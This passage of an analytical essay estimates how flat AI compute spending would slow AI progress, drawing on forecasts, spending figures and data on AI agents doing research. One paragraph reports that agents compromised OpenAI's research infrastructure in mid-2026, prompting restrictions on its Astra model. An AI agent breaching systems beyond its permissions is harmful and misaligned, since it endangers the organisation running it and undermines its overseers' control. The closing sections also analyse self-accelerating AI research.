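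Some levelling remained. A curve whose slope falls as compute grows explained 97.2% of the variation, although a more flexible curve will always fit at least as well. Such falling returns would be flattening in the strict sense, and slower spending would then delay progress more. In a forecast using this curve, a slowdown in compute delays AI's ability to complete one-week tasks by seven years, compared with two years in the main forecast.

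The check uses only two model families, both from 2024, before most developers trained their models to reason at length. It supports the theory's claim that training compute lengthens the horizon by a steady percentage, but it doesn't test the other claim, that software progress depends on experimental compute. In the theory, that dependence accounts for almost half of the effect of a slowdown, since λ/(λ + β) is 0.49 with the OpenAI figure.

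### What OpenAI's spending plans implied

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at the rate projected for the final year. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

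AI agents would then complete one-month tasks 50% of the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stayed on trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because higher reliability comes later on any path, so more of the progress towards it would happen during the slowdown. For instance, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would be one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 would be four years late.

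The dates themselves are now too late. GPT-6 Astra already handles tasks of about a working week, and one-month tasks are only two doublings away. If METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months holds, agents would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability around mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan begins.

The faster trend also doesn't fit the theory well. If the horizon's doubling time is proportional to that of compute, cutting it from 7 months to 3.6 should have required compute to grow more than 20-fold a year instead of fivefold. OpenAI's total computing capacity was growing about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, and no public evidence suggests that growth has sped up that much since. Either a given increase in compute now lengthens the horizon more than it used to, or research has sped up for reasons other than experimental compute, plausibly including help from AI agents.

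### If spending stopped growing altogether

A simpler calculation uses the growth rates of compute directly. Suppose a laboratory spends the same amount on training every year. Its compute still grows, because chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. The usual trend is for compute to grow fivefold a year. Suppose also that each doubling of effective compute brings the same amount of progress, as it roughly does on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

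If software progress depends wholly on compute, as in the model above, it slows by the same proportion as compute does. Progress then runs at

ln(1.49) ÷ ln(5) = 25%

of its present pace. If software progress instead continues by itself at a rate of s per year, the pace is

(ln(1.49) + ln(s)) ÷ (ln(5) + ln(s)).

The answer then depends on s. Epoch AI's Anson Ho discusses values of 2.23 (his reading of the MIT experiments), 3 and 10. The last column of the table assumes a milder slowdown than flat spending. Spending grows 1.7-fold a year, like the capital spending of the large cloud companies, and compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

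| Software progress | Pace with flat spending | ECI points per year (now 14) | Pace if spending grows 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends wholly on compute | 25% | 3.5 | 57% |
| Independent, 2.23-fold a year | 50% | 7.0 | 71% |
| Independent, 3-fold a year | 55% | 7.7 | 74% |
| Independent, 10-fold a year | 69% | 9.7 | 82% |

At 25% of today's pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take four years. Progress could continue at that rate for as long as chips keep getting cheaper, though it would feel like a standstill to people used to the current pace. At 69%, the same progress would take about 17 months.

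An intermediate case is probably more realistic than either extreme. If software progress is tenfold a year and half of it depends on growing compute, which is roughly the split in Forethought's comparison, flat spending would slow AI progress to 47% of its present pace. If software progress is only threefold a year, the pace would fall to 40%.

The estimates also depend on how fast computation gets cheaper. With Epoch AI's confidence interval for the yearly gain in price-performance, 36% to 66%, the lowest figure in the table becomes a range of 19% to 31%. Laboratories that rent their chips may not get the full gain, at least not immediately. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year because supply was tight, even though chips offered more performance for the money. A general halt in spending growth would presumably ease that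 shortage.

When a company buys its chips, slower spending growth slows the growth of its total computing power only gradually, because old chips keep working. For example, an owner's yearly purchases might have been growing 1.7-fold in dollars and about 2.5-fold in computing power. If the owner then freezes its purchasing budget and retires no chips, its total computing power still grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and growth then falls gradually towards 1.49-fold. This is why Epoch AI's Josh You sees no reason to expect a "wall" if frontier compute growth slows around 2029.

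### Whether software progress needs growing compute

The gap between 25% and 69% comes from one disagreement about what limits research into better methods. If the limit is the number of large experiments a laboratory can run, flat spending slows research almost as much as it slows training. But research can continue on much the same hardware if the limit is the supply of good ideas, skilled people or well-chosen data.

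Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has given direct testimony for the first view. He said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers can't find out which ones still work at large scale without running big tests, and the tests have to get bigger as the models do. Ho adds that some ideas are of little use until there is enough compute for larger models. Training a model to reason, for example, would probably have done little for GPT-2, but it made a large difference to the models of 2024 and 2025.

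The best evidence for the second view is the progress made in 2025, when training compute grew little. But research budgets rose that year, and in the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, software progress comes from experimental compute, not from the size of the final training run. A decisive case would be a laboratory whose total research compute stayed flat for a year or more while its staff and data budgets grew.

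Something like this nearly happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when the company restricted work on its Astra model after agents compromised its research infrastructure and the model showed possible signs of critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59% in one week of August, but researchers moved their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total compute hardly changed, so the episode doesn't show how research would fare with less. It does suggest that a laboratory with a fixed budget would move compute to wherever it was most useful, which would soften a slowdown somewhat. The theory assumes that experiments and training always grow together, so it leaves this effect out.

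Whitfill and colleagues also add researchers to the model. For software research, they give researchers about two-thirds of the weight and experimental compute the remaining third, and they note that OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of researchers has been growing more slowly than compute. With the same weights and flat spending on compute, the horizon would grow at 34% of its present pace if hiring continued, and at 22% if staff numbers also stayed flat. The second case is more likely, since investors who stop raising the compute budget would probably not keep paying for a rapidly growing staff.

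Even if compute is the limit, research would slow gradually. In the idea production function, the growth rate takes time to adjust to a change in effort, and it takes longer when effort is growing slowly. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months while compute is growing fast. If spending stopped growing and λ is 1, the half-life would be nearer two years. In that case, software progress would still be running at half its old rate after one year, 37% after two years and 28% after five.

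### What could end the rise in spending, and what could prolong it

The largest technology companies show no sign of a freeze yet. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together that comes to about $740 billion, 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025.

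The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. This means that their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investments. A company in that position has to borrow, sell shares or run down its savings to keep spending.

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to the Reuters article *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also judged that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. If profits fell short, lenders and shareholders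 could withdraw at the same time, and spending could fall rather than just stop growing. The calculations above would then be too optimistic, because cheaper chips would no longer be enough to keep compute rising.

For now, investors are willing to pay. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November from its stock-market listing and a private share sale (Stanciuc, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By the end of the first day of trading, the market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) also mentions investors' worries about a possible bubble. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $107 billion would pay for more than two and a half years of computing, but if spending kept growing fourfold a year, the money would last just over a year.

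Revenue therefore matters more over a longer period. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. This growth can finance a lot of chips, and it is a better sign than a share sale because customers are paying for what the models already do. Serving those customers is also a competing use for the chips.

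OpenAI and Anthropic can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling compute with chips that improve 1.49-fold a year, the world would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI considers growth on that scale feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

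The expansion will continue for a while because of decisions already taken. Large data centres take about two years to build, and by Bloomberg's count Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, some of it in leases lasting up to 30 years. A loss of confidence in 2027 might therefore not reduce the compute available for training until 2028 or 2029, unless companies broke contracts or left buildings unfinished.

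Progress could slow for reasons other than money. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress could slow or plateau before 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. Companies could also choose to slow down. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to pace their work, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged.

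### AI agents as a new source of research effort

Studies of research productivity measure effort by the number of researchers, who take decades to educate. A laboratory with enough chips can start a thousand more AI agents in an afternoon. If agents can do research, effort could keep growing after hiring and budgets have levelled off.

OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily. The September report gives figures for mid-August 2026, and OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives them for October.

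| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's agent use per day, at list prices | just over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agents' working time per human workday, in eight-hour days | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The median researcher's use quadrupled in about two months, consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. This growth can't continue for long, because twelve more monthly doublings would bring the figure to almost $10 million per researcher per day. Even the October level comes to about $600,000 over a working year, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the prices it charges customers. The heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

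Hours of agent time are a poor guide to how much research gets done. Agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without human intervention, up from 13% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may just have become better at choosing what to delegate. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the complex code that serves models to users. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for pre-training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

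A survey question offers a rough way to value all this help. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This implies that a team of 60 with agents would be as productive as a team of 100 without them, so agents multiply each person's effect by about 1.7. If people have two-thirds of the weight in software research and compute stays the same, research input rises by about 40%. These answers are opinions about a hypothetical choice, and people may overrate tools they enjoy using.

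Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, tried to measure the effect on progress itself. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI assistance supplied about 38% of Anthropic's current progress. The estimate depends heavily on the choices made in the analysis. The speed-up was only 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices.

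Research done by agents still depends on spending, because agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. But better software can make each agent more capable or let it run on less computing power. A laboratory with a fixed set of chips can therefore get more research effort every year, and can use that effort to improve the software again.

### When software research could feed itself

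Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on the *returns to software research*, r. Doubling all the research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. In the idea production function, r equals λ/β.

Suppose AI agents do all the research, the hardware never changes, and every doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Suppose also that the first doubling takes 12 months and λ is 1.

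| Returns (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

With returns below 1, each improvement adds less to the research effort than it adds to the difficulty of finding the next one, so progress slows. Progress accelerates if returns are above 1, even without more chips, which researchers call a *software intelligence explosion*. The acceleration in the last row can't continue indefinitely, because the formula would produce infinitely many doublings in about 41 months, and some physical or mathematical limit would prevent that.

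Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, as Ho shows in his review for Epoch AI, and the estimate for OpenAI, 0.95, is close to 1. Two corrections would change these estimates in opposite directions. Many of them assume that software progress is threefold a year. If it is tenfold, the same research effort has produced about 2.1 times as many doublings, and r rises in proportion. But if half of measured software progress came from using existing inventions in larger training runs, research effort produced only the other half, and r falls by half. If an estimate of 0.95 needed both corrections, the first would raise it to 2.0 and the second would lower it to 1.0.

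The need for experiments raises the threshold for accelerating progress further. With fixed hardware, better software multiplies the number of AI researchers but gives them no more chips for testing their ideas. If research labour has two-thirds of the weight, as in the version of the model that includes people, only that part of the effort grows, and r has to exceed 1.5 for progress to accelerate. OpenAI's figure is 0.95. This calculation may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If some questions can be answered only by a large training run, adding more AI researchers would not produce the result any sooner. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important constraint as others disappear.

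Ho thinks the bottleneck will probably prevent an explosion, but he gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as 100,000-fold software progress in one year. Automated researchers might find many improvements that work at any scale, or a few that make much better use of the compute a laboratory already has. Improving training data might also take fewer large experiments than improving algorithms. But Ho asks why people haven't already found such improvements if they are easy to find.

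Agents could make up for much of the lost spending even if the loop never accelerates. This estimate uses OpenAI's figures again, with returns of 0.95 and two-thirds of the weight on labour, but with agents doing all the labour. With flat spending, experimental compute and the compute that runs the agents both grow 1.49-fold a year, and every gain in software also makes the agents more productive. Software progress then settles at about 2.8-fold a year, and overall progress at about 60% of the pace that the same model gives when compute grows fivefold a year and a human staff grows 1.6-fold. With human researchers, the figure was 34% at best. The estimate for agents assumes complete automation, which no laboratory has reached. It also assumes that methods which make training more efficient reduce the compute needed to run agents by the same factor, but a laboratory can improve one without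 the other.
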